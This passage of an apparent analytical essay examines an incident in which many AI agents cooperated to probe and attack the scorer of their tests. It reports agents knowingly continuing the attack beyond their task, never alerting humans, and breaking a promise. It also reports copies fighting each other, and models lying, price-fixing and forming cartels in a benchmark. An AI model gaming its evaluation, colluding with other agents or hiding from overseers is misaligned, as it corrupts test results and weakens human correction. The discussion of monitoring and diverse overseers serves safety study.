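The agents at OpenAI avoided many of the difficulties the theory predicts because their interests hardly conflicted. One agent could pass its test without making another fail, and copying a discovery did not make it less useful to the agent that found it, so the agents had little to bargain over and little reason to lie. Anthropic's three copies, whose goals could not all succeed, fought each other. The two cases involved different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the distinction Hammond and colleagues draw between miscoordination and conflict.

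Some agents risked their own success to help the rest, which common interests alone do not explain. To learn how scoring worked, for example, an agent sometimes had to end its run early or try something that could ruin its task. Suppose such an experiment lowers the volunteer's chance of passing by 50 percentage points but raises that of each of 200 others by one point. The expected number of passes rises by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, yet a selfish agent would refuse and wait for someone else to volunteer. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of such free-riding.

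Judging by their recorded reasoning, the agents had several motives. Some volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had almost nothing to lose by helping. One that still had a very large budget worried about giving it up, but concluded that its own prospects might be near zero and that the sacrifice was rational. Another promised to run an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. It went ahead after a different agent pressed it to keep its promise. It cited fairness as well as the benefit to the others, whereas a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense would have considered only the benefit.

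Other agents calculated in a more self-interested way. The agent that first proposed a method for observing the scorer set up an ambitious version of it near the end of its run. It then estimated that the experiment had more than a 10% chance, and perhaps more than 20%, of ruining its task, and less than a 5% chance of helping. It removed the experiment minutes before submitting its answer.

Ethical rules occasionally constrained the agents too. One asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and accepted a veto from another agent that considered this manipulative. But many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so.

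An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour gives a rough idea of how common these motives were. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 25 were responding to a direct assignment or division of labour, and 21 wanted to help peers or return favours. Agents could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the classifications closely. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what determined its choice. The evidence therefore shows that agents pursued a goal over several days, but not that they judged every action by its consequences.

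### How training may shape cooperation

The agents may have helped one another because their training taught them to. Developers train some models to work as subagents under an orchestrator, an agent that divides a large task and assigns the parts. A subagent learns to treat messages from another agent as instructions. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this training was an important reason its agents deferred to one another. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate in some situations, but the investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose.

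If this explanation is right, the agents cooperated mostly out of habit, not because they had reasoned their way to an agreement. They might stop cooperating if their interests seriously conflicted, and a hostile agent could exploit the habit by giving them orders. Anderson would be more worried if the agents had learned from training that working together generally helps them succeed, because they might then coordinate in settings that look nothing like subagent training.

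Because the agents' failures were closely linked, Anderson warns that a situation that leads one agent to misbehave may do the same to thousands of copies at once. Many safety arguments rest on evidence that current models don't pursue the same hidden goal in every situation, which doesn't rule this out. He therefore recommends using different models, ideally from different families, to monitor agents. Testing each agent alone also isn't enough, since Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond have shown that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even when each member accepts it.

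He also expects groups that form this way to have more ambitious goals than individual agents usually do, because an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help. The incident gives this idea mixed support. Agents looked for others mainly when they were stuck, and they set up a new board after OpenAI unknowingly erased an earlier one. But their goal was still to pass a test, which is not ambitious.

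Training agents differently could replace collusion with other problems. If developers reward each agent for its share of a group's success, agents may exaggerate their contributions or hide useful work so others cannot take credit for it. If developers train agents to compete, they may learn to exploit one another. Anthropic attributed the lying and price-fixing by some Claude models in Vending-Bench Arena partly to training meant to help them resist hostile agents. Anderson says this behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, although Andon Labs found that the model still formed some cartels. Agents that resist manipulation may also hold more tightly to their own instructions, which can cause problems when those instructions conflict, as they did for Anthropic's three copies.
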